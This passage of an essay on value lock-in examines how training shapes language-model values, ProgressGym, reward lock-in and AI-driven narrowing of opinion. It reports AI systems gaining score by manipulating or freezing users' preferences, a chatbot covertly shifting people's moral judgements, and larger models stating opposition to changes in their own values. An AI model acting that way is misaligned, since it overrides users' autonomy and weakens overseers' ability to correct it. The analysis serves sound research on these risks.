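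Defenders of life extension also reply that old people are set in their ways partly because their brains have aged, and that a treatment for ageing would keep their minds flexible. Survey evidence gives this only limited support. On several questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating after the age of 30, an age at which hardly anyone's brain is impaired by ageing. Danigelis and colleagues, however, found plenty of change in people over 60. If brain ageing were the main obstacle, we would expect people to keep updating their views in their thirties and change them little after 60. People's views may settle in their thirties because they have chosen their friends, their party and their career, and rejuvenation would leave all of these in place.

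Another reply is that institutions can replace office-holders without waiting for them to die. The essay from The Roots of Progress suggests, half seriously, a mandatory retirement age of 350 for influential positions. If a field of science opens up after its leading figure dies because outsiders feel free to contribute, that person's retirement might have the same effect. Term limits could do the same for governments.

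Rotation changes who holds office but not what the population believes. A retired 400-year-old judge can still vote, and the new judge may come from the same generation. Rotation would therefore help most where better views were already common and only the people in office blocked them. Someone also has to enforce it. A democracy might do so for centuries, but a ruler with loyal AI staff would retire only by choice.

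Generational turnover also has a moral downside that is often overlooked in this debate. When a generation that has lived under slavery dies, its descendants know about slavery only secondhand and may be easier to persuade that it was not so bad. Cohort replacement moves society towards whatever the young believe, which is not guaranteed to be better. A population that had abolished slavery and then stopped ageing might keep it abolished more reliably than a series of generations would.

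### Ageless humans and AI systems

These surveys cover only people with ordinary lifespans, and most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States over about 45 years, so nobody knows how a person's views would change over three centuries. Views that look settled at 40 and at 80 might stay the same at 300, or they might shift each time the person began a new career or family. The panel data give slight support to the second possibility. Kiley and Vaisey found more updating among older people than among the young on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. They suggest that people may not form clear opinions on some matters until later life makes them relevant. Ageless people would keep meeting new situations, but they would never face some of the old ones, such as caring for a frail parent.

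The surveys also cover ordinary citizens, so we can infer little from their averages about a permanent ruler, who would be one person with unusual interests and would probably hear less criticism than anyone else.

AI systems fit neither account well. If a system has fixed weights and no memory, what it learns in one conversation can't change its dispositions in the next, so its views may be more settled than any human's. But its developers can retrain it or replace it with a new version, and its attitudes may then change within days. This is closer to cohort replacement than to persuasion, except that the developers decide which attitudes to aim for. In a government staffed by copies of one system, no younger generation would arrive with other views, so any moral change would have to come from further training or from arguments that persuaded all the copies. We can't infer from human survey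 data how likely either would be to work, because people's views settle through childhood, friendship and habit, and AI systems acquire their values differently.

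## Experiments on AI systems and the freezing of values

AI systems acquire their values through training, which researchers can repeat as often as they like. This allows experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can save a copy of a language model, train it on new material, compare its answers to the same questions before and after, then return to the saved copy and try something else.

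A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. Its developers then post-train it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the kinds of answer that people or other AI systems rate more highly. Either stage can change the opinions the model expresses.

### Whether further training changes a model's values

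*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four models through post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on another popular dataset.

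Preference training on a standard dataset then made less difference. Most shifts on abortion, immigration and climate change were 13 points or smaller, although one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more common. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different values, preference training did reshape the model's values. A model's values may therefore survive further training only because the training data never favored different ones.

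Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, deliberately trained against a model's existing opinions. They fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model on survey questions that most American Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, using a different mixture of the two parties' answers for each copy. The most Republican copy almost never gave the Democratic answer, while the most Democratic copy gave it 99% of the time. They then tried to bring each copy back to an even balance.

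A second round of supervised fine-tuning returned all eleven models to balance, using a mixture of 40% to 60% Democratic answers. Preference training left more of the original leaning in place. A balanced mixture hardly moved the models, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other party. When the training included a form of reinforcement learning, some models didn't return to balance with any mixture. A developer could presumably still rebalance those models with supervised fine-tuning, so their opinions were hard to change but not permanent.

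A model's history also affected how easily its opinions changed again. Liu and colleagues compared models that had favoured the Democrats throughout three stages of training with models that had switched from Republican to Democratic. Further training towards the Republican side reversed 28% of the relevant answers in the first group and 83% in the second. After only two stages, the figures were 26% and 37%. If the same holds for moral views, a model retrained to oppose slavery might be easier to train to defend it than a model that had opposed it from the start.

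Opinions can also pass from one model to another without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues had their one-sided models answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tried, the smaller models picked up some of their teacher's leaning, even though none of the tests was an opinion survey. A state that trained each generation of AI officials on the previous generation's work could therefore preserve a moral view without anyone choosing to.

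These experiments used small models answering multiple-choice questions, and more capable models may behave differently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares the stated preferences between outcomes of models of increasing size. Larger models gave answers more opposed to future changes in their own values. According to the paper, this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. A model's stated dislike of retraining doesn't affect the retraining unless the model can act on that dislike.

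*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will abruptly become harder to steer as they become more capable. One proposed test is to find the least training needed to reverse a model's refusal to do something, and measure how much general ability the model loses in the process. If the hypothesis is right, that loss should rise steeply beyond some point. The paper offers this as a way to disprove the hypothesis, not as a finding.

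### ProgressGym

Changing a model's values helps moral progress only if someone knows which way to change them. People training a model in 1750 would have used the opinions of their time. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark aimed at this problem, using historical texts to test whether AI systems could keep up with changes in values or even anticipate them.

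They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained a small and a large Llama model on the texts of that period, which made 18 models in all. These models stand in for the people of their time. A set of 5,104 questions turns each model's moral outlook into a list of 19 numbers, and the benchmark scores how closely two lists match. There are three tasks:

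- **Follow.** The AI system must keep its values close to those of the stand-in humans as they change from century to century.
- **Predict.** The system learns from the values of each century so far, but scores more for matching later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The stand-in humans also learn from the system's answers, and the score depends on how close they come to the values that people later held.

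Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. One retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other projects recent changes forward, either one century ahead along a straight line or two centuries ahead along a curve, and trains the system on the forecast. They combined these with two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from pairs of answers, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a model of people's ratings. The table gives the best score for each combination.

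| Task | Training | Current values | Straight-line forecast | Curved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | DPO | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Follow | RLHF | 4.28 | 6.24 | 6.75 |
| Predict | DPO | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Predict | RLHF | 23.25 | 27.16 | 29.49 |
| Coevolve | DPO | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |
| Coevolve | RLHF | 38.65 | Failed | Failed |

Scores on different tasks aren't comparable because they sum different numbers of comparisons. Within a task, forecasting helped with RLHF but not reliably with DPO. Even on the prediction task, the best result came from a system that made no forecast. Two of the forecasting runs failed because training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the differences are too small and inconsistent to show that anyone can forecast moral change this way.

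A straight-line forecast can also get the direction of change wrong. By 1750 the Atlantic slave trade had been growing for generations, so a system that projected the trend forward would have predicted more slavery, not abolition.

The models that stand in for humans are also a weak point. Nearly all the documents are in English, and Qiu and colleagues found that the models had limited ability to reflect past values. Each model started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model had some exposure to arguments against slavery.

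The benchmark also measures moral change rather than moral progress. To avoid building in their own moral opinions, its makers made no assumption about which direction of change is better. A system scores well if it resembles later people, so one that anticipated a century of growing cruelty would score well too.

### Reward lock-in

ProgressGym's third task allows for AI systems that change the people they learn from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the incentives of such systems. Developers usually train AI as if a person's preferences were fixed. If the preferences can change, the system may score better by changing them or by keeping them the same.

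Their simplest example is about a man called Bob. Each day, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. Bob rates the two actions differently depending on his state of mind:

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
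| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system's goal is to maximise the total of Bob's daily ratings, each made in his state of mind that day. Leaving him alone for three days gives a total of 30. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a rating of −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the next two, a total of 100. Over two days, the total would be 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. The system therefore has an incentive to convert Bob only if it plans at least three days ahead.

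One possible remedy is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out normal, the system then leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him. If he later recovers and asks it to stop, it scores highest by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because a believer will say he wants to keep seeing the theories.

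Scoring by someone's original preferences doesn't always keep the person the same, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate and then keep him in it.

The same numbers can also describe a change that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and the conspiracy theories with reminders to exercise. She hates the reminders until she has exercised, and then wants more of them. Many people would say the system should encourage Diana but leave Bob alone, so a designer can't tell moral improvement from corruption just by looking at how a person's ratings change. An AI adviser that talked a slave owner into freeing his slaves might also receive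 the ratings in Bob's table, since the owner would resent the advice at first and be grateful for it later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such systems and find problems with all of them. The most cautious goal lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the action to inaction. The system could then take no action at all with Bob and Diana, and it could never argue for abolition to the slave owner, although other people still could.

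This theoretical analysis uses invented ratings and doesn't measure how often real systems behave this way. But it shows that a system could lock in someone's values without any plan to do so, just by maximising a score that its designers thought harmless.

### Whether AI use narrows the range of opinion

A society's moral views often change because a few people disagree with the rest. If AI systems made minority opinions harder to find, they could slow moral change even if no one had deliberately fixed people's preferences.

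Liu and colleagues found one way this could happen. When a model answered directly, it gave the majority's opinion more often than that opinion appeared in its training data, at least on questions the training had covered. If 90% of the answers in the data defended slavery and 10% opposed it, we would expect the trained model to oppose it less than 10% of the time. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were much closer to the proportions in the data.

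In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that people and AI could reinforce each other's beliefs. A chatbot learns its users' opinions and repeats them. The users treat this as independent evidence and become more confident. The next version then learns from these more confident users.

In their mathematical model, *n* users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. The system gives each user's opinion a weight of *a*, and each user gives the system's opinion a weight of *b*. Everyone also keeps gathering fresh evidence. The group ends up confidently wrong if

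*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

The product on the left is the factor by which confidence grows each round, as it passes from the users to the system and back. If it is 1.1, a piece of early evidence counts about 14,000 times as much after 100 rounds. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the early evidence outweighs it, and what everyone believes depends on chance events in the first few rounds. If the product is below 1, old opinions fade and the group finds the truth.

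With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold. Lock-in looks this easy only if the weights stay the same as the group grows, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the system gave each of its *n* users a weight of 1/*n*, the product would equal *b*, and the group would go wrong only if users trusted the system more than themselves. The example also assumes that users never talk to each other and never realise that the system is repeating their own views.

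Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 AI agents playing the users and another playing the authority they consulted. The agents started with a range of opinions from Reddit on four contested subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, they converged near one extreme or the other. But every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and received no outside evidence. They may have agreed partly because they shared the model's leanings.

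The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the chat site switched to a new model version, since most other influences would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

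They checked this by individually following between 181 and 272 of the heaviest users, depending on the measure. Each switch was associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Topic entropy, which is higher when messages are spread more evenly across topics, fell by 0.106, and a measure of how much conversations differ from each other fell by 0.101. The corresponding fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

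We can't tell from these figures how many people changed a moral opinion, or whether anyone did. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets will mention fewer religious ideas to it without becoming less religious. New versions also differ from old ones in ability and tone, which could change what people ask for even without a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues accept that something else may have changed around the same dates, and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised trials, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

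### Short-term effects and lasting ones

A small experiment gives better evidence that chatbots can change moral opinions, because it had a control condition. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with one without those instructions. The persuasive chatbot moved people's judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a large shift, and the other chatbot had no effect. Two weeks later the shift had grown to 1.0 to 2.1 standard deviations. The participants hadn't noticed that anyone was trying to persuade them.

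The chatbot could make people either stricter or more lenient, so the same technique might spread a moral reform or suppress one. It didn't change how severely people thought wrongdoers should be punished, which suggests the effect was narrower than a change of moral outlook.

Two weeks is also far too short to show that a change is permanent. If the effect had a half-life of one year, about 97% of it would remain after two weeks and almost none after 50 years. With a half-life of a million years, practically 100% would remain after two weeks, and no study of 53 people could detect the difference between that and 97%. The lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define must last at least millions of years, so something would have to keep renewing the effect long after the original conversations.

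A feedback loop between people and AI might freeze values, but only if nobody interrupted it. At present, developers can interrupt it by changing what their models learn, and they do revise the values they aim for. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026, and expects to change it again. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, several times since 2024.

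These revisions keep the models' values open to change, but they leave the choice of values largely to the companies. Users who dislike one company's choices can switch to another's model or persuade each other without using AI. If one ruler controlled every model, users could not switch to one that someone else controlled.

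## What different kinds of lock-in leave open to change

Lock-in could mean that a single ruler controls every AI model, but a world could also lock in a doctrine, the loyalty of its population, a voting system or a set of borders. Each would leave different things open to change.

We can compare these kinds of lock-in by following one wrong, slavery, through each of them. Slavery is in one respect an easy case, because enslaved people could describe what it did to them, and many escaped, rebelled or published accounts of their lives. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that societies moved away from cruelty and subjugation because the victims spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, because their makers could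 design them never to complain.

Suppose a civilisation runs a billion digital clerks. Officials start a fresh copy for each job and delete it afterwards. The clerks' designers trained them to always sound cheerful, but some of the work distresses them. Nearly everyone regards them as office equipment. An engineer studying their internal computations notices patterns that resemble distress in animals, and begins to think it is wrong to treat the clerks this way. In this example, she is right. For each kind of lock-in, we can ask whether subjects could come to agree with her, whether rulers could, and whether either group could then change what happens to the clerks.

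### Fixed values and halted inquiry

The most rigid kind of lock-in fixes a list of values and stops anyone from re-examining it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution that feared value drift could do this. It would watch for signs that its AI officials had changed, such as endorsing something that less-informed versions of themselves strongly rejected, or signs of doubt about the founding principles in their internal computations. If an argument kept producing these signs, the institution could build a weak AI system to recognise the argument and keep everyone away from it. When a decision seemed to depend on the argument, officials would choose a second-best but safe option.

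A powerful enough institution could stop the rest of the world from doing philosophy too, so its values could last even if they would not withstand scrutiny.

The institution's tests can detect that a mind has changed, but they can't distinguish a moral discovery from corruption, so the engineer's idea would set off the alarms. An official who had read her findings might want to stop deleting clerks. A copy of the same official, restored from a backup made before anyone had heard of the engineer, would see this as a betrayal of the founders, who thought clerks were equipment.

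Recognising the clerks might also threaten the regime. The methods that keep a ruler in power include resetting AI officials to earlier versions and testing them in simulated crises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They add that designers may be able to build systems that such treatment doesn't harm. If the designers had failed to do that, accepting the engineer's argument would mean giving up some of the tools that made the regime permanent, so the ruler would have a strong motive to ban her subject.

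A ban on moral philosophy would be hard to confine to philosophy, since the engineer made her discovery by studying software. To be sure that nobody repeated it, rulers would have to restrict research on AI minds and perhaps on pain in animals. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an extreme version, in which an institution halts technology and all other social change so that it never has to apply its values to an unfamiliar case. The timing of the halt would then matter a great deal, since a delay of ten years might allow a civilisation to invent digital clerks and mistreat them for as long as it lasted.

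Inquiry can also stop without a ban. If managers judge the clerks only by their speed and error rates, nobody has a reason to look for distress. With or without a ban, the most likely outcome is that nobody ever thinks of the argument.

### A permanent ruler who may still reflect

A secure ruler might allow free inquiry. The engineer could then publish her findings, and most people might come to agree with her. People who ran their own clerks could stop deleting them if the law allowed it. But only the ruler could end the practice everywhere.

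In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that the future could stay open under a global dictator, who might reflect at length or later give up power. But he thinks a dictatorship makes extensive reflection less likely. Moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against opponents, which a dictator does not have to do. He also thinks that anyone who became a global dictator would be more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic. This second worry applies less to a ruler chosen by agreement among the major powers than to one who fought for the position.

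A ruler can also reflect without questioning anything important. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the way politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, then ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. A ruler might spend ten thousand years asking a superintelligent adviser how best to serve humanity and never ask whether anything besides humanity matters. Everyone would then know the engineer's argument, but it would have no effect on the law. If the ruler did take the argument seriously, the outcome would depend on whether moral reflection tends to improve people's values.

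### Populations designed to approve

MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictator with AGI would be much more likely to support the regime sincerely than to hate it in secret, as subjects often do in fiction (his example is *The Handmaid's Tale*). They would support it because someone would have designed them to. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose those of their biological children. A ruler with such subjects would not need surveillance and could safely allow free speech, since nothing anyone said would turn people against the regime.

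What the population supports matters greatly for the clerks. If people approve of whatever the ruler decides, the mistreatment would end overnight, without opposition, if the ruler changed their mind. If people instead approve of the existing arrangements, including how the clerks are treated, a reforming ruler would face a population that sincerely wanted the old law back. In that case, the engineer might look at the same patterns and feel no concern. If a flaw in her design let her feel some, other people might find her argument as odd as a claim that tools have rights.

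The same thing could happen in a democracy if parents and companies each designed new minds to share the respectable opinions of the day. Together they would entrench the prevailing norms, even though none of them would be trying to stop moral change.

People might also fix their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could shake it, and a political extremist who proves his loyalty to a party by making it irrevocable. He thinks ordinary people might face strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of whatever their community condemned. Some of these people would have no reason to ask for a reversal, such as someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and also wants to go on wanting this. Since nobody forced these changes on people, overthrowing a ruler would not undo them.

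Self-modification could settle an issue even if few people did it in any one year, because nobody who did it could be persuaded afterwards. Suppose that nobody dies, and that each year 1% of the people who are still open-minded come to agree permanently with the engineer, while another 2% make themselves certain that clerks are equipment. After a century, about 32% of the population would agree with her, 63% would be unable to, and 5% would still be open to persuasion. If the two rates were swapped, 63% would agree with her and 32% would be unable to. These rates are invented, but the example shows that a good argument could fail to persuade most people simply because it spread too slowly.

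### Making newcomers on purpose

MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on generational turnover, as Planck thought scientific progress did. If so, it may need new beings who learn about the world from scratch, without anyone putting "too heavy a thumb on the scales" of their moral views. Survey evidence supports this only in part, since Americans came to accept same-sex relationships more because people changed their minds than because younger generations replaced older ones.

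Copying minds would tend to remove newcomers, because every copy arrives with the opinions of its original. But a society with this technology could also create newcomers on purpose, by training a new group of minds every decade on varied material, leaving their moral conclusions open, and listening to them. Researchers could even run an experiment that would be impossible with children. They could train a thousand minds separately, show the engineer's findings to half of them, and count how many in each half objected to the treatment of the clerks. If minds with very different educations kept raising the same objection, that would be some evidence that it was more than an accident of upbringing.

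No education is neutral, however, because someone has to choose the texts and decide which answers to reward. Liu and colleagues found that models picked up a teacher's political leaning even from its answers to mathematics questions. Copying would also be a problem. A thousand copies of one newcomer share one outlook, and if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win every election. A society could let the newcomers speak without voting, but the older population could then ignore them.

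The newcomers might also matter morally. If a government created minds to get fresh opinions and deleted the ones whose opinions it disliked, it would be treating them much as it treated the clerks.

### A fixed procedure with open results

A constitution can fix how a society makes decisions without fixing what it decides. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people who are very unsure what they want from the long-term future might still create stable conditions for deliberating about it. These conditions could be set up so that only the results of the deliberation could change them. AI systems could enforce such a constitution as reliably as any other.

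The engineer would have a good chance here, because if she persuaded enough voters, the law would change and the government would obey it. Nobody would have to overthrow a ruler or wait for one to reconsider. But the clerks can't vote, and the voters benefit from the clerks' work.

The outcome could depend on the details of the procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish procedures designed to give everyone what they want from those that best combine people's guesses about what is right. Suppose that 60% of voters believe that deleting clerks is wrong, but 70% want to keep their cheap services. The practice would survive a vote on what people want but not a vote on what they believe is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may vote to show loyalty to a social group, and that a majority may ban things that only a minority values.

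### Powers that cannot conquer one another

The world might also end up with several permanent powers and no overall ruler. MacAskill thinks defenders could have a permanent advantage in conflicts between star systems, whereas castles and trenches gave them an advantage only until new weapons overcame those defenses.

The first division of territory might then last indefinitely. If each power kept whatever it reached first, the strongest power at the time would control almost everything, while an auction would favour the richest. A more principled scheme might also go wrong if its principles were mistaken. MacAskill thinks this division could come surprisingly soon after AI began to accelerate technology. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

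Each power might have any of the systems already described, from a ban on inquiry to a democracy. Suppose there are ten powers, each with an independent 20% chance of accepting the engineer's argument. At least one of them is then likely to protect its clerks (about an 89% chance), but it is very unlikely that all ten will, and on average eight will not. A single world government with the same 20% chance would protect all the clerks or none of them. If each power has the same number of clerks, the expected share protected is 20% in both cases.

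A reformed power could not use force to free its neighbours' clerks, as Britain did when it used its navy against the slave trade, but it could set an example or pay its neighbours to treat their clerks decently. If decent treatment would cost a neighbour $2 billion a year, and the reformed power would pay up to $5 billion a year for it, any price in between would leave both better off by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this moral trade. They think advanced AI could make such contracts binding and easy to negotiate, so that a minority who cared about digital minds could improve those minds' lives considerably.

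Caring about the clerks would also expose the reformed power to threats. A hostile neighbour could create millions more clerks and mistreat them until the reformed power paid it to stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of all resources. They say they haven't studied threats in depth. So we can't assume that bargaining between permanent powers would help the clerks overall.

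The engineer's argument runs into trouble at a different point in each of these worlds:

| Kind of lock-in | Can subjects' beliefs change? | Can rulers' beliefs change? | Who can change practice? | What happens to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, inquiry halted | Only on permitted subjects | Hardly ever | Nobody, where the fixed values apply | Usually nobody forms it |
| Permanent ruler who may reflect | Yes | Yes, if the ruler is willing to listen | The ruler, and subjects where the ruler allows it | Subjects may accept it, but the ruler can ignore it |
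| Population designed to approve | Hardly at all, unless the ruler's do | Yes, unless the rulers have fixed their own | The ruler, if there is one | Nobody forms it, or it persuades almost no one |
| Fixed procedure, open results | Yes | Yes | Voters and the officials they choose | It can succeed |
| Several permanent powers | In some powers | In some powers | Each power at home, and abroad only by example or trade | It probably succeeds somewhere, but not everywhere |

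### Lock-in that protects openness

A fixed procedure leaves the most room for reform, but something has to keep the procedure in place. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in. A world where inflexible bad values are permanently unlikely to take over must already have stabilised something, so a world that is sure to stay open has locked in at least its own openness. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Overcoming Bias quotes him as saying that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thoroughgoing lock-in of values.

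The narrowest such rule would only forbid anyone to make their values irreversible for everybody else. It would not address digital clerks, but it would keep the engineer's case from being closed permanently. A permanent list of rights would protect more but carry more risk, because it could preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. A guarantee of equal rights for all human beings, and only them, would have been an enormous improvement in 1750. If it were permanent, it would also exclude the clerks forever. A guarantee for all persons would let later courts decide whether a clerk was a person.

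Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

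MacAskill thinks expiry dates are especially useful for questions we aren't yet wise enough to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have. He also suggests that a law's term could be measured by the amount of computation that has taken place instead of by the calendar. If digital minds thought a thousand times faster than humans, a 20-year law would govern them for what felt like 20,000 years.

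Expiry dates threaten good laws as well as bad ones, since a law to protect the clerks would lapse on the same schedule as a law that allowed people to delete them. Expiry dates also don't suit a ban on permanent lock-in, because if the ban lapsed for even a year and someone used that year to create a permanent lock-in, it might be impossible to renew the ban.

MacAskill would also delay the large-scale settlement of space, for instance by requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that treaties signed now might be worse than ones written later with the help of superintelligent AI. An expiry date would partly answer this objection, but the treaty would not delay settlement if it expired just as settlement became practical.

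### The long reflection

A more ambitious proposal, which philosophers call the long reflection, is that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then postpone irreversible decisions while it works out what is ultimately valuable. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a Global Priorities Institute description of this period as lasting "perhaps tens of thousands of years", possibly with the help of improved cognitive ability. Humanity might decide whether to spread to the stars only afterwards. Other suggested lengths range from centuries (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in 2018).

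This would give the engineer plenty of time to make her case, but the clerks would have to wait for the verdict. If a civilisation kept a billion of them running while it reflected for 10,000 years, they would work a combined ten trillion years before it decided whether their distress mattered. As a precaution, it could stop using them, but that would already give some weight to the engineer's side of the argument. A long reflection therefore needs interim rules, and these can't be neutral on the questions people are reflecting on.

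Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the proposed long reflection "spectacularly bad". In his later review of MacAskill's book, he doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. His warning about central powers that freeze values also applies to any power strong enough to impose the reflection. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the disagreement is fundamentally about values, because Hanson has little interest in making the future good by present human standards. Even if that is true of Hanson, people who care deeply about present values also have reason to fear a central power that might never give up control.

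The reflection might also require the kind of decision it was supposed to postpone. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this objection to Stocker and Hanson. Its examples are decisions about space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement. Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. A government can lift a ban on leaving the solar system but can't call back settlers travelling at close to the speed of light. The objection is strongest for global governance, since whoever enforced the pause might refuse to end it.

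Larks (2022) worries in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. The example of the clerks gives this some support, because the engineer would have found nothing if her society had stopped studying AI systems. But a society could postpone settling other stars and still do plenty of engineering at home, so the worry depends on how much the reflection prohibits.

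*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to be ready for extremely powerful technologies, and that fixing these flaws will be a long process that may fail. One flaw it lists is that we don't realise how bad we are at philosophy and long-term strategy. If that is right, people might end a long reflection too early because they feel sure they have finished.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Its provisional conditions include keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, and making these structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.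 A viatopia would not require a ten-thousand-year pause, but someone would still have to protect it, so Hanson's worry about central power applies to it too.

### Whether a procedure can amend itself

Any permanent procedure embodies contested values. Under one person, one vote, every voter counts equally, and everyone else counts only if the voters care about them. A procedure based on reflection treats considered opinions as better than inherited ones, which many religious traditions would dispute. Deciding whether the clerks may take part comes close to deciding whether they matter.

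A defender of such procedures can reply that a good one would allow its own amendment, so that people could correct its assumptions later. History partly supports this reply, since all-male parliaments in many countries gave women the vote. But women had campaigned for it, often for decades, whereas clerks trained never to complain would depend on others to campaign for them.

The amendment rule also needs a rule for amending it. If a simple majority could change anything, the winners of one bad election might abolish elections. If the rule required a larger majority, it would permanently favour whatever arrangements came first. The United States Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. Until 1808, it also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and prohibited any amendment to that clause. Congress's ban took effect on the first day the Constitution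 allowed it.

A right to amend is also of little use if too many voters can't change their minds. Suppose that protecting the clerks required a constitutional amendment supported by three-quarters of all voters. In the earlier example, 2% of open-minded people made themselves certain each year that clerks are equipment. After 16 years, there would be enough of these certain voters to block the amendment, even though the procedure for passing it would still exist. After 46 years, they would be a majority.

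To keep amendment possible, a constitution would have to limit how far people could fix their own beliefs or design those of their successors. This limit also reflects a contested value, since some people would see it as an attack on their freedom to shape their own minds or raise their own children. The critics are therefore right that no procedure is neutral, but a fixed list of values isn't neutral either, and people would have no way to correct it.

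### Locked ranges and repeating cycles

Some lock-ins would allow values to keep changing forever, but only within a closed set of states. For example, morality might improve and decline in an endless cycle. Suppose that every thousand years, reformers win the clerks protection from deletion. The protection lasts for 300 years, then people forget why it mattered and the deletions start again.

Buchanan and Powell define moral progress as improvement on the status quo, so each of these reforms counts as progress by their standard. Albersmeier would add that a later reversal doesn't cancel it. The reforms would also matter greatly to the clerks who existed during the good centuries. But moral progress in such a world would never accumulate, because the thousandth cycle would be no better than the first. If the number of clerks stayed the same, 70% of their working lives would fall in the bad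 centuries.

Where the range of values left open by a lock-in lies can matter more than whether values keep improving within it. If the treatment of clerks were scored from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), a world that drifted between 6 and 9 with no overall direction would always be better for them than one that rose from 1 towards 4. The rising world would have more moral progress, but because its score could not pass 4, it could keep improving forever only in smaller and smaller steps.

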